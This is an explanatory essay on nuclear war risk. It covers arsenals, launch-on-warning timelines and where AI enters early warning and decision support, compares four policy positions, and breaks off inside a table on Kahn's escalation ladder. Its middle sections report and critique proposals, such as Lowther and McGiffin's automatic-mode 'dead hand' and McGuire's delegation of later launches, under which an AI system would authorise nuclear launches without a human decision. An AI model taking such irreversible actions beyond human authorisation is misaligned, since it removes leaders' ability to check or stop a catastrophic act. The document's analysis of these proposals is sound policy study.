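# Nuclear war as a catastrophic threat: AI in launch decisions and the effects of fear

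## How a nuclear launch is decided and where software enters

Nuclear war is war in which at least one side uses nuclear weapons. It has happened once, in August 1945, when the United States, then the only country with such weapons, destroyed the Japanese cities of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. No two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war with each other, although governments have planned for, modelled and feared one since 1945. Militaries are now adding artificial intelligence (AI) to some of the systems that would detect an attack and help a leader respond, which revives an old worry that a machine's mistake could start a nuclear war. Fear of nuclear war also affects what governments build and how people live, whether or not one happens.

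### The weapons

Nine states have nuclear weapons. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, puts the world total at about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles and available for use. The rest were retired but not yet dismantled.

| State | Usable warheads | Of these, on missiles or at bases with operational forces |
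|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 |
| China | 620 | perhaps 34 |
| France | 290 | 280 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 |
| India | 190 | perhaps 12 |
| Pakistan | 170 | none or almost none |
| Israel | 90 | none or almost none |
| North Korea | 60 | none or almost none |

Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads sit on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. This smaller group matters more for questions about decision time and software.

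The world total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads. The usable stock grew by roughly 130 over the year, partly because SIPRI revised its estimate for Russia. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) forecasts that the total will soon start to rise too. All these figures are estimates, and they are becoming less certain. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range forces, expired in February 2026, and the official data that came with it stopped. Britain no longer publishes the size of its arsenal, and in March 2026 France announced that it would enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing the size.

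### Deterrence, second strike and launch on warning

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that it would lose more than it could gain. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation, which works only if the victim could still retaliate after being hit. States protect this ability, called second-strike capability, by hiding missiles in submarines, moving them around on trucks or burying them in hardened silos.

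Missile silos are vulnerable because their locations are known. A single modern missile can carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target, and Kristensen and Korda note that one such missile could knock out up to ten silos. A government that expects to lose its silos this way may plan to launch their missiles after it detects an attack but before the attack lands, a policy called launch on warning. This saves the missiles, but the government must act on sensor readings before anything has exploded, and it cannot recall an intercontinental missile after launch.

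A government can instead wait for the first detonations, or ride out the whole attack and retaliate with whatever weapons survive. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a study of American nuclear command for the Federation of American Scientists, finds elements of all three approaches in US plans. The US government deliberately doesn't say which it would follow. British policy leans much further toward waiting. At least one British submarine is always on patrol, and its captain carries a letter from the prime minister with instructions in case all communications are lost. Retaliation under those instructions can come days after the attack.

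China, by contrast, seems to be moving toward launch on warning. The US Defense Department has assessed since 2022 that China is building an "early warning counterstrike" capability, with satellites, large radars and more than 100 missiles already loaded into new silos. China still pledges never to use nuclear weapons first. Launch on warning is formally compatible with that pledge only if the warning is correct, because China would then be responding to an attack already in flight.

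### From detection to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of people, sensors, links and procedures a state uses to detect an attack, decide what to do and transmit orders. Its designers must ensure that the weapons always fire when the legitimate authority orders it and never fire otherwise, and these two demands are in tension. The American system is by far the best documented, so the account below follows Hays's description of a hypothetical Russian missile attack on the United States.

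The process begins with early warning from infrared satellites, which detect the heat of the rocket motors soon after launch. Few timings have been published, but Kristensen and Korda report a US estimate that China's comparable satellites can detect a launch within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three to four minutes.

Officers then have to judge whether the signal is real. They look for confirmation from a second kind of sensor, normally ground-based radar, which can detect a missile only after it climbs above the horizon. The rule that two independent methods must agree is called dual phenomenology. It is meant to keep a fault in one type of sensor from being mistaken for an attack. Meanwhile, the command centres open a series of conference calls, first to assess the warning data. If the evidence grows stronger, a missile attack conference brings in the president, the secretary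 of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Strategic Command, which is responsible for US nuclear forces.

Advisers can counsel the president, but only the president can authorise nuclear use. A military aide who is always nearby carries a briefcase with war plans and secure communications, and the president proves his identity with codes from a card he keeps on or near him. He then chooses from prepared options or from plans that Strategic Command has adapted to the crisis.

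The Pentagon's command centre turns the president's choice into an emergency action message, a short encrypted code, and sends it by several routes at once. Satellites and radio carry it to the missile fields and bombers. Aircraft trailing very long antennas broadcast it at frequencies low enough to penetrate seawater, so submarines can receive it without surfacing.

Crews who receive the launch message check it against sealed codes they already hold. Two people must act together, and no one person knows enough to complete the critical steps alone. Most US weapons also have electronic locks that open only with an authorised code. The missiles then launch and cannot be recalled, though bombers can still turn back.

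Other states assign launch authority differently. In India, only a political council chaired by the prime minister can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. In China, the authority lies with the Central Military Commission. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, cites research suggesting that the commission's orders would probably go straight to the launch units, skipping the joint commands.

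### How many minutes are left

Missile flight time limits how long a launch decision can take. A missile fired between the Russian and American heartlands takes about half an hour to arrive. Hays estimates 15 to 30 minutes of warning for an intercontinental attack, but only minutes for missiles fired from submarines or from within the region.

The president gets roughly ten minutes of that time to hear the briefing, ask questions and choose, assuming the missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. The satellite alert takes four minutes. The other delays are secret, but this estimate allows six minutes for radar confirmation and conferencing, and ten to send the order, fire the missiles and get them clear. Those steps total 20 minutes, while a missile fired from a submarine offshore might arrive in 15, five minutes too soon to complete them even if the president took no time to decide.

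Leaders in India and Pakistan would have even less time, because the countries are neighbours. Over distances short enough to ignore the Earth's curve, a missile on its most efficient path coasts for about √(2R/g) seconds, where R is the distance in metres and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. For the roughly 690 kilometres between Islamabad and New Delhi, that gives about 375 seconds, or a little over six minutes, plus roughly another minute while the motor burns. If an alert took four minutes to arrive, as in the Chinese case, a leader would have about three minutes for everything else, which is too short for the American sequence.

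Warhead storage has made this less alarming than it sounds. Analysts have long assumed that India keeps its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime, and they count all of Pakistan's as stored. If a leader cannot fire within three minutes, there is no need to decide that quickly. That extra time may be shrinking, though. India is putting missiles into sealed canisters and may have begun occasional submarine patrols with live warheads. Both countries also field missiles that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and radar operators cannot tell which is coming. In May 2025 Indian conventional strikes hit Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, although both governments took care to keep the fight conventional.

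### Three kinds of software

Software can enter this chain at sensing and warning, decision support (sorting information, making forecasts or recommending options while a person decides), the transmission of orders, and launch itself. Its role at each stage depends heavily on the kind of software.

Nuclear warning systems have used computers for decades, mostly for rule-based automation. An engineer writes a rule, for instance that a heat source of a certain brightness on a certain path triggers an alarm, and the computer applies it. Such a system can be badly wrong, as when a partly automated Soviet network reported an American attack in 1983, but engineers can read the rule afterwards and look for the fault.

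Machine learning works out its own rule from examples. It often performs better on messy data but is much harder to inspect. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, add that history offers very few nuclear crises to learn from. This shortage probably affects advisory systems more than warning systems. Sensors have recorded many test firings and space launches, so a warning system has plenty of single rockets to train on, though no mass attack. A system meant to advise a president in a nuclear crisis has almost no examples. Su and colleagues argue that this gap pushes developers toward language models, AI systems that are trained on huge amounts of text and that answer and reason in words. There is serious doubt about whether such models give sound advice under extreme time pressure.

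### What is publicly known in 2026

Little is publicly known about the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and most of what is known concerns three countries. Kristensen and Korda consider it clear that machine learning now contributes to many NC3 systems. They report a prevailing assumption that it mainly does supporting work, such as predicting maintenance needs, running training simulators and routinely monitoring forces, and that it has no role in targeting, crisis advice or launch authority. This assumption is reasonable, but the field is secretive and outsiders cannot check it.

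The appeal of AI is most obvious in sensing and warning. Hays describes American plans for AI that would combine data from many radars and satellites, follow objects from one sensor to the next and cut false alarms. If this worked, leaders would get a clearer picture sooner and have longer to confer. But while the older US warning satellites went through strict certification for nuclear use, the newer and more numerous ones may supply data without it, and Hays sees no settled answer on how far to trust that data. Making a detector more sensitive also means more false alarms, even though it misses fewer real attacks. For China, Saalman's survey of official, technical and media sources lists AI functions in radars and early-warning platforms but does not establish how much anyone relies on them.

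The evidence on AI for decision support consists mostly of stated intentions. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress that the command would use AI to speed up human decisions. He also said there was still a gap to bridge before AI could enter the nuclear systems architecture, which suggests that little was in place. A Pentagon programme announced in December 2024 covers generative AI for command and control and decision support, but for the military in general. Salem reports in *STRATCOM* that Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, listed NC3 modernisation and the integration of AI side by side, which leaves unclear whether the AI is meant for NC3.

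The transmission of launch orders gets less attention than it should. Saalman lists the US Air Force's nuclear radios and terminals among the equipment that AI may help diagnose, and the next generation of American command satellites could use AI to spot faults and manage links under attack. Corrupted software at this stage could block a genuine order or, if authentication also failed, pass a false one.

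No government has acknowledged handing the launch decision to AI. The nearest precedent is Perimeter, a Soviet system that developed from older automation and was designed to retaliate after the leadership's death. US policy keeps a human "in the loop", meaning that a person must approve the action before it proceeds, and in 2024 the American and Chinese presidents jointly affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The term NC3 needs care in talks between the two countries. Su and colleagues point out that in China it refers mainly to the software and applications of command systems, whereas in the US it covers a much wider infrastructure.

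India has said almost nothing about AI and nuclear weapons. Saalman found that India uses AI in manufacturing its nuclear-capable missiles, and that a long 2022 defence ministry report on military AI never uses the word "nuclear". Even less information is available on Russia, Britain, France, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, so outsiders mostly have to rely on the general assumption that Kristensen and Korda report.

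### Threat models

The claim that AI makes nuclear war more likely is too vague to test. A threat model makes it specific. This is a structured account of how a harm could come about, which specifies who acts, what triggers the events, the steps that follow, the result, and which safeguards have to fail.

A false warning could start a nuclear war when no attack has occurred. In one scenario, a machine-learning system misreads an unusual pattern of heat and radar echoes as a mass launch. Officers accept the reading, the conferences convene, and the president, whose silo missiles are vulnerable, orders retaliation with minutes to spare. For this to happen, the second sensor must fail to contradict the first, or the software must have blended the two so thoroughly that they no longer count as independent. The officers must also fail to doubt the system, and the president must decide not to wait.

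AI could also raise the risk of nuclear war without being part of NC3. Saalman summarises a 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing, which argued that AI-assisted reconnaissance could let the United States find and track mobile missile launchers. China and Russia would then be less confident that they could retaliate after a first strike. Even imperfect tracking could weaken deterrence, because doubt about retaliation is enough. In a crisis, a government with that doubt would feel pressure to fire before it lost its missiles, and in peacetime it would have a reason to adopt launch on warning. A rule keeping AI away from the launch order would not prevent this, because people could make every one of these decisions themselves, on accurate information.

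## Four positions on nuclear fear and AI

People who study nuclear weapons disagree about how seriously to take the danger of a false warning and the separate danger of a missile force that can no longer be hidden. Their advice on AI falls into four broad positions. Supporters of restraint want people to stay alarmed about nuclear war and want tight limits on AI. Supporters of selective use would use AI for warning and analysis but leave the launch decision to people. A few American deterrence specialists want to automate part of the retaliation. Sceptics think people have always feared nuclear war too much, or at least are wrong to fear that a machine will start one.

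Restraint seems to be the most common view in print. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, used the chatbot Perplexity to search for works since 2022 that mention both subjects, and got several hundred results. Lin set aside the US military's own views and anything on arms control, and found the rest mostly negative about AI in nuclear operations. The most common worry was escalation, especially by accident. A chatbot search is a crude survey, and the view's popularity doesn't show that it is right.

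### Restraint

The argument for restraint runs roughly as follows:

1. A nuclear war could kill many millions of people.
2. Organisations that run complex, fast-moving systems eventually have serious accidents, however careful they are.
3. AI makes nuclear command faster, more complex and harder to understand.
4. Governments should therefore treat nuclear war as a live danger and put strict limits on AI in nuclear operations.

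The second premise, the least obvious, comes from the study of industrial accidents. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that certain technologies will have accidents no matter how well people run them. His normal accident theory applies to systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee (interactive complexity) and in which a failure in one part spreads to others before anyone has time to understand it (tight coupling). A "normal" accident is one that the design makes inevitable, even if it is rare.

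The opposing theory, high reliability theory, holds that a well-run organisation can handle dangerous technology safely for decades. *High reliability organizations* (2019), an essay on the Understanding Society blog, lists the theory's recommendations, including leaders who put safety first, several independent channels of communication and decision, constant training, and learning from near misses. The American nuclear arsenal seems to support the theory, since no accident has ever set off a nuclear explosion. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, tested the two theories against the arsenal's history in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a series of close calls in formerly classified archives that were not apparent from the arsenal's good safety record.

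Sagan's conference paper *Limits of safety* gives three reasons why care is not enough to prevent accidents. Backup safety devices often share a hidden weakness, so one cause can disable several at once (a common-mode failure). The systems are also tightly coupled, so when one fails, others quickly follow. And people in nuclear organisations protect their own interests, so they learn less from near accidents than they should. Sagan expected states with new nuclear forces to run even greater risks.

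Common-mode failure, in which one fault defeats several checks at once, can make a false warning much more likely to go undetected. Suppose three checks each miss a false warning one time in a hundred. If the checks are independent, all three miss it one time in a million. If a shared fault, such as corrupted data, also makes all three fail together one time in a thousand, the chance of a miss rises to about one in a thousand. A fourth check with the same weakness would barely lower it. Dual phenomenology, the rule that two kinds of sensor must agree, is an attempt to avoid such shared faults. Software that blends satellite and radar data before an officer sees either could reintroduce them.

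Sagan studied Cold War bombers, missiles and radars. James Johnson's book *AI and the Bomb* extends the worry to AI. According to a review published by the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, Johnson's main concern is inadvertent escalation, in which a state's action leads to a nuclear war that the state did not expect. Johnson also describes an "AI-security dilemma", a new form of the old problem that whatever one state does to feel safer makes its rival feel less safe. Johnson uses the term catalytic nuclear war for a case in which a terrorist group or a state without nuclear weapons uses AI to set nuclear-armed states against each other.

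The stability–instability paradox is usually taken to mean that two states that could destroy each other will avoid nuclear war but still feel free to fight small wars. In *Revisiting the stability–instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare*, Johnson uses fictional scenarios to question whether small wars would stay non-nuclear once both sides fight with AI. Such scenarios can show that this escalation is possible, but not how likely it is. If Johnson is right, this danger, like the tracking of mobile missiles, would begin outside NC3.

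Daryl Kimball, who writes for the same association, turns these worries into policy. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, argues that faster warfare will leave less time for judgement, and that commanders may receive menus of options from an algorithm that leaves out the more creative ones. Leaders under stress are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Kimball calls the human-in-the-loop principle "necessary" but "insufficient", because the nuclear states have never agreed on what it means or how to enforce it. The proposed remedies include:

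- a formal commitment by the nuclear states, ideally binding, to keep human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons
- automated "firebreaks" in command systems that block AI-enabled steps toward nuclear use
- a move away from plans that call for prompt retaliation
- regular reports on AI in nuclear operations, with independent audits

Restraint is a more moderate position than its language suggests. Kimball objects to reckless use of AI but would still allow nuclear weapons to deter a nuclear attack. Sagan does not insist on abolition either. *On the Brink*, Sagan's review of a history of American nuclear accidents, calls a force of a few hundred weapons a valuable goal and adds that no American policy requires more than a thousand on a hair trigger. Normal accident theory, which underlies the position, has a large gap because it implies that an accident will come but gives no rate.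 It fits a nuclear war in ten years as well as one in a thousand. The close calls in Sagan's archives all ended safely, so a supporter of high reliability theory can count them as successes.

### Selective use

Several supporters of selective use have worked on military AI inside the Pentagon. They object that supporters of restraint compare AI with an ideal officer. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that tired, angry or badly trained people make fatal mistakes in war, and that algorithms might reduce the reliance on them. Faster detection could also give a leader more time. If software cut two minutes from the steps before the American president's ten-minute decision, the president would have a fifth more time to think. But this assumes that the military would leave the extra minutes to the president, and the military might instead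 come to expect faster decisions.

Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, want to divide the work by ability, since machines are often better at speed and precision and people are often better at context and judgement. A good combination could strengthen deterrence by improving early warning and making second-strike forces more resilient. But they do not think that adding a person to the loop is enough, because someone who has watched a reliable machine for hours is unlikely to notice its one serious error and take over in time. During the Iraq war in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, with people in the loop both times.

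For this reason Depp and Scharre spend much of their article on what the person sees and does. They ask whether the military should require two AI systems, with different algorithms and training data, to agree, much as satellites and radars must now. They also note that the wording of a program's reports matters. If it detects signs of a missile being fuelled and reports "fueling", an analyst may look for more information, whereas "preparing to launch" is already a conclusion and may be wrong.

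They also say the United States should never build a dead hand, a system that ensures retaliation even if the leadership is dead, or put nuclear weapons on drones that can return to base. Launching a missile is a decision to strike, but a government could send an armed drone on patrol before deciding whether to strike, and would then depend on the drone's radio links and onboard software. In 2017 the US Army lost contact with a small drone, which then flew more than 600 miles from southern Arizona to Denver.

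Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, is more cautious. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) sees clear value and little risk in using AI for warhead design, weapon safety and security. The harder problem is AI outside NC3 systems that affects a nuclear decision. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and a huge number of ordinary intelligence networks and sensors feed into them or could. If an intelligence office uses a language model for routine analysis, the model's output might shape what the president hears without the president or the advisers knowing. Shanahan therefore wants agencies to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

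Shanahan also concedes that the risks would probably outweigh the benefits if AI greatly sped up nuclear decisions or reduced the human role in them, which is close to Kimball's view. They still differ, largely on the default, which for Shanahan is to continue adopting AI while the military studies its side effects and bans particular uses that turn out to be too dangerous.

Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, is more enthusiastic. On the ChinaTalk podcast episode *Nukes and AI*, McGuire calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong because AI will greatly help warning and detection. McGuire says the president must still decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but limits this rule to the first use. Once nuclear weapons are flying, McGuire expects commanders to delegate many decisions to AI, perhaps including further launches. This is a significant concession,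 since most of the deaths in a nuclear war could come after the first launch.

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, would judge each use of AI by a number. They suggest that governments agree to keep the risk of an accidental launch below, for example, one in ten million a year. To estimate the risk they borrow a method from reactor safety, the event tree, which follows a fault through each safeguard that might stop it. For one kind of fault:

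annual risk = number of such faults per year × probability that every safeguard fails

With one false warning a year and the three checks from the earlier example, the risk is one in a million if the checks are independent, which is ten times too high. With the shared fault, it is about ten thousand times too high. Saltini and Pan admit that these methods deal poorly with human and organisational failures, which are Sagan's main subject. They also admit that governments may find the risk impossible to calculate, but they think even discovering that would be useful.

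Whether AI helps may also change over time. Horowitz argues that people first trust a new technology too much, then too little after it disappoints them, and finally learn what it can do. An early-warning algorithm could be dangerous in the first stage because officers believe its false alarms. In the second, they might ignore it when it correctly says that an alarm is false. Horowitz's remedy is training and experience, which should work for routine jobs such as sorting radar data. It is less convincing for advice in a nuclear crisis, because almost nobody will ever experience one.

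Horowitz also predicts that states will take more risks with AI if they doubt that they could retaliate after a first strike, and names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as possible examples. This is a problem for selective use as a policy, because even if the United States followed every rule that Depp and Scharre propose, a more frightened government that did not could still create the danger. Horowitz acknowledges that the evidence needed to settle the argument does not yet exist. There may be time to gather some. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), an interview with the online defence publication War on the Rocks, Scharre and Depp said that nuclear AI was "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to uses such as planning and intelligence analysis.

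### Assured retaliation

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, think the greater danger is that the United States will respond too slowly. They start from Albert Wohlstetter's argument that deterrence depends on second-strike capability, not on matching the enemy's weapons. Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, made this argument in the 1950s in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*.

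Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, add that a country needs time to detect an attack, choose a response and send the order to strike back, and that the time available is shrinking. Soviet bombers needed hours to reach the United States, while ballistic missiles need half an hour or less. Lowther and McGiffin quote a RAND engineer who says a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might arrive six minutes after launch. In the American sequence, about ten minutes pass before the president begins to decide. An enemy that noticed this might conclude it could destroy the leadership before anyone ordered retaliation, and deterrence would fail.

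They consider three ways out before they turn to AI:

- The United States could build forces that survive a first strike, for example by putting its land-based missiles on trucks and trains. It would have to change its modernisation plans radically and accept that many Americans, possibly including the leadership, would die before it responded.
- It could strike first when intelligence shows that an attack is imminent. Lowther and McGiffin call this contrary to American values but think it might be better than the destruction of American society.
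- It could place fast weapons near its rivals so that they have equally little time, and hope that shared danger leads to arms control. This fails if one power, such as China, refuses to take part.

Their fourth option is a command system that uses AI to detect an attack, pick from responses that the president has already approved, and direct the forces. Lowther and McGiffin explain how it would work in a follow-up published about five years later, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. Soon after an election, the new president would review many possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and show the president the response closest to that earlier choice. In automatic mode, it would match the incoming attack to a response and authorise the launch itself. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic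 mode and tell the enemy, hoping to discourage an attack.

The proposal is strongest on the president's lack of preparation. Presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises, so a president might have to make the most important decision in history without practice, in less than ten minutes, while moving to a safe place. A choice made calmly in peacetime could well be better. But that argument supports rehearsal and manual mode, since a president could prepare this way and still decide personally on the day.

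The case for automatic mode is weaker, and calling it a "dead hand" obscures part of the problem. As Depp and Scharre describe the Soviet Perimeter system, its sensors look for signs that a nuclear attack has already occurred. It then waits for a signal from senior commanders and, if none comes, gives launch authority to a relatively junior officer. Lowther and McGiffin's system would instead respond to weapons still in flight. The president would have decided in advance to launch on warning, so a false warning that passed the system's checks could start a nuclear war when nothing had exploded.

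Lowther and McGiffin answer that several algorithms of different design would assess the same data, and a person would step in unless all of them agreed. They point out that the United States has had about three dozen accidents with nuclear weapons since 1950, and that redundant safety features kept any of them from causing a nuclear explosion. Sagan interprets the same kind of record as a warning. The disagreement depends on whether the algorithms would fail independently. That is doubtful, because no mass nuclear attack has occurred and all of them would have to learn from simulated ones. If the simulations left something out, every algorithm might miss it.

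In 2019, Lowther and McGiffin conceded that AI was "no panacea" and that its failures were numerous, and said their main concern was decision time, whichever solution the country chose. They oppose handing nuclear decisions to a general AI and accept that a president might refuse to choose responses in advance. Depp and Scharre reply that the United States should strengthen its second-strike forces instead, which is the first option on Lowther and McGiffin's list. If enough submarines and their communications would survive an attack, nobody has to respond within six minutes.

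### Scepticism

The two best-known sceptics, the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, reach the same conclusion for different reasons. Waltz thought nuclear weapons had kept the peace so well that people should stop worrying about them, whereas Mueller thinks the weapons have hardly mattered.

Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, considers what a government can expect to gain by fighting. Before nuclear weapons, leaders could convince themselves that victory would be easy, as Britain and France did before the Crimean War in 1853 and 1854. Against a nuclear state, the closer an attacker comes to winning, the more likely it is to provoke its own destruction. Waltz argues that governments will not run that risk for small gains and will find large gains too dangerous to pursue. He finds it odd that, after decades without nuclear war, "a happy nuclear past leads many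 to expect an unhappy nuclear future."

Waltz also thought that deterrence was easy. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a critical review, quotes Waltz's view that even a low probability of a highly destructive reply is enough. In simple terms, an attacker should hold back whenever

p × L > G

where p is the probability of retaliation, L is what the attacker would lose and G is what it hopes to gain. If the loss is a hundred times the gain, any probability above 1 per cent is enough. On these terms a dead hand is pointless. Raising the probability of retaliation from 90 to 99 per cent would deter almost nobody new and would add the risk of a false alarm. The formula assumes that someone is calculating, however. It offers no protection against an accident, or against a leader who believes an attack is already under way.

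In *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities*, Waltz (1990) rejects the common beliefs that deterrence is fragile and that its failure would mean Armageddon. He later wrote in The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?* that states with nuclear weapons had never fought one another, though he admitted that India and Pakistan had continued to shed blood over Kashmir for a time. India and Pakistan's strikes on each other in May 2025 make the claim false as he stated it. A weaker version, that nuclear states avoid large wars with each other, still fits the record.

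Waltz and his main opponent, Sagan, debated in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* whether more nuclear states would make the world safer. Waltz trusted governments to see the danger and act carefully. Sagan replied that organisations control the weapons and make mistakes that no leader intends. Arms Control Wonk's blog post *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls this an unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz has to be right every time. That is a good reason to take rare accidents seriously, but it does not establish how much governments should spend on preventing them or which precautions work.

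Mueller denies that deterrence kept the peace. In the 2018 essay *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*, republished by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Mueller argues that leaders who had lived through the Second World War needed no further reason to avoid a third. Mueller also argues that the Soviet Union preferred to encourage revolutions abroad and never seriously considered attacking Western Europe, citing the historian Vojtech Mastny, who studied the documents of the Soviet-led alliance and found that all its war scenarios assumed a Western attack.

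Mueller then lists predictions that failed. In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow said it was certain that several nuclear weapons would go off within ten years. That same year John F. Kennedy thought ten to twenty countries might have a nuclear capability by the next election. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau said the world was moving unavoidably toward nuclear war. Mueller concludes that people have either been extraordinarily lucky or overstated the risks.

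There are other possibilities. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year, the chance of getting through the 81 years since 1945 without one would be 0.99⁸¹, or about 44 per cent. Avoiding war for that long would not have taken unusual luck, yet most people would still consider a 1 per cent annual risk far too high. The failed predictions show that experts who were certain of disaster were wrong, but they are much weaker evidence against experts who thought it merely possible.

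A government could believe that nuclear war is a serious risk and still accept Mueller's argument that some precautions against it do more harm than good. By Mueller's figures, the United States spent $5 trillion to $10 trillion on its nuclear arsenal during the Cold War. Fear of other countries getting the bomb also led to harsh sanctions and helped win support for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which killed more people than the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In *Atomic Obsession*, Mueller (2009) adds that public anxiety has not risen and fallen with the size of the arsenals, as it should if people were responding to the danger itself.

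Mueller concedes that disasters were possible and that a healthy respect for the danger led to better safety practices. This weakens the argument that the good safety record shows the fear was unnecessary, since fear may have helped produce that record. Waltz's theory raises a similar problem, because deterrence works by frightening people. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?*, another essay critical of nuclear alarm, is more modest than either, conceding that nobody really knows why there has never been a thermonuclear war.

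A newer kind of scepticism is specifically about machines. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest essay, argues that no government is likely to hand a launch decision to AI, for several reasons:

- An enemy could manipulate the data that the system receives, and there are no past nuclear wars to train it on.
- Political leaders are confident people who would not give up the most important decision of their lives. Authoritarian rulers are even less willing to share power.
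- Armed forces have little need for such a system. They want AI to find and follow moving targets quickly, whereas nuclear weapons mostly go to large targets that planners have picked in advance.

The essay also cites a study of more than 9,000 published AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is useful evidence about what China is buying, although a secret programme might not appear in them.

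The argument about leaders is strongest against the idea of a president asking a machine whether to start a war. It is weaker against a dead hand, which a leader might see as a way to keep control after death. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system was a step toward one. Horowitz also suggests that authoritarian rulers might automate more than others because they often distrust their own officers, and a machine will not refuse an order or join a coup. AI can also influence launch decisions that people still make. Shanahan worries, for example, about hidden AI in intelligence reports.

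The essay does take the threat of nuclear war itself seriously. It argues that AI is already making a human decision to go to war more likely by intensifying arms races, spreading false information and speeding up weapons. Hypersonic gliders can manoeuvre around sensors, which may leave leaders with fewer than ten minutes after detection, even though the gliders are not much faster than ordinary long-range missiles. The essay agrees with Lowther and McGiffin that decision time is shrinking but draws the opposite conclusion, that governments should limit the weapons instead of automating the response.

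The disagreements come down to a few factual questions. The table shows the answer that each position needs for its advice to make sense.

| Question | Restraint | Selective use | Assured retaliation | Scepticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is nuclear war? | Likely enough for lasting alarm | Likely enough to require great care | More likely as decision time shrinks | Very unlikely (Waltz and Mueller); rising because of human decisions (AI Frontiers) |
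| Do backup checks fail independently? | Often not | They can, with good design and training | Yes, if the algorithms differ enough | Well enough so far |
| Does AI in warning reduce mistakes? | It adds new and less visible ones | Yes, if people know its limits | Yes, and it saves vital minutes | Little depends on it |
| Does deterrence require a reply within minutes? | No | No, if forces can survive an attack | Increasingly, yes | No; a small chance of retaliation is enough (Waltz) |
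| Would a leader let a machine launch? | Perhaps, by small steps | Perhaps, if the state fears losing its forces | Yes, with responses chosen in advance | No (AI Frontiers) |
| Does fear of nuclear war do more good than harm? | Yes, it leads to safeguards | Yes, if it leads to careful rules | Yes, when the enemy feels it | Yes, it makes states cautious (Waltz); no, it causes waste and war (Mueller) |

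## What nuclear war scenarios can and cannot show

The four positions rest partly on claims about nuclear war between nuclear-armed states. No such war has ever happened, so planners and researchers write scenarios, which are made-up but plausible sequences of events, such as a border clash that grows into a nuclear exchange. Armed forces use scenarios to decide what weapons and plans they need, and safety researchers use them to look for weak safeguards. Risk analysts try to estimate probabilities from them, while campaigners and novelists use them to persuade the public. A scenario that works well for one of these purposes may be useless for another.

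### Herman Kahn and the escalation ladder

Herman Kahn, a physicist who joined RAND in 1947, did much to make the scenario a standard tool of nuclear planning. In *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, Millett (2014) credits Kahn with convincing the US Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to many outcomes, some much worse than others. Kahn insisted that his scenarios were hypothetical, and he put no probabilities on them.

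To build a scenario, an analyst starts from a recognisable version of the present, adds a trigger such as a blockade of Berlin, and works out how each government would probably respond. The story can branch wherever a leader faces an important choice, and the analyst can follow each branch separately. According to *The Use of Scenarios*, an essay from the Hudson Institute, the think tank Kahn co-founded, this method makes analysts deal with details they would skip in an abstract discussion and gives them artificial case histories where real ones are scarce.

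Critics objected that such stories could be unrealistic enough to mislead people. The essay replies that nobody is using them to predict anything, and that events observers would have called implausible have often happened in history. The second point is a good reason to imagine unlikely events, but it also makes a bad scenario hard to recognise, since an analyst can defend almost any plot by saying that the future is often surprising.

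Kahn's best-known scenario, from *On Escalation* (1965), is a general one that arranges conflict into a ladder of 44 rungs. The ladder starts with what The Harvard Crimson (1965) described as a crisis in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, and ends with each side firing everything it has. Six thresholds divide the rungs into seven groups.

| Rungs | Kahn's name for the group | Examples |
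|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Subcrisis manoeuvring | Solemn diplomatic declarations |
| 4–9 | Traditional crises | Dramatic military confrontations |
| 10–20 | Intense crises | Large conventional war; "barely nuclear war" |
| 21–25 | Bizarre crises | A local nuclear strike meant as a warning |
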